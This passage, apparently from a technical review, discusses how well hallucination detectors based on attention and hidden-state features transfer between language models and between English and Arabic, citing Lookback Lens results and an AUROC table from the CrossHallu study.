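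The weights also don't carry over directly to a new model because its heads have different functions. In van Dijk's experiments, no head position was useful in all three models. Chuang and colleagues moved Lookback Lens from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to a 13-billion-parameter one by running both on the same texts and learning to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On question answering with marked passages, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model. These two models are closely related, so transfer between unrelated models could be considerably harder.

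A detector for translation should ideally work in many languages, including those without labelled data. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between English and Arabic, but on answers to questions instead of translations. They used 772 questions in both languages and trained a small neural network on hidden states, attention and word probabilities. Its attention features measure how much the weights change from one layer to another, not how much attention the prompt receives. The table gives the AUROC:

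| Model | Arabic answers, trained on Arabic | Arabic answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

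Alansari and colleagues write that transferring a detector between languages always lowered performance, but Phi-4-mini lost nothing from English to Arabic. SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, scored below 0.5 in both directions, so a detector trained in one language tended to rate hallucinations in the other as safer than correct answers. The test sets had only about 200 questions, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between Phi-4-mini and SILMA is too large to dismiss.

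Even the successful transfers required some data in the new language. Before applying a detector, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately for each language, because Arabic answers had systematically lower word probabilities. Rescaling requires no labels, only a batch of typical outputs. Hidden states were the most informative features in most tests. Attention features were moderately useful on their own, but they noticeably improved transfer in only a few cases, such as from English to Arabic with Aya.
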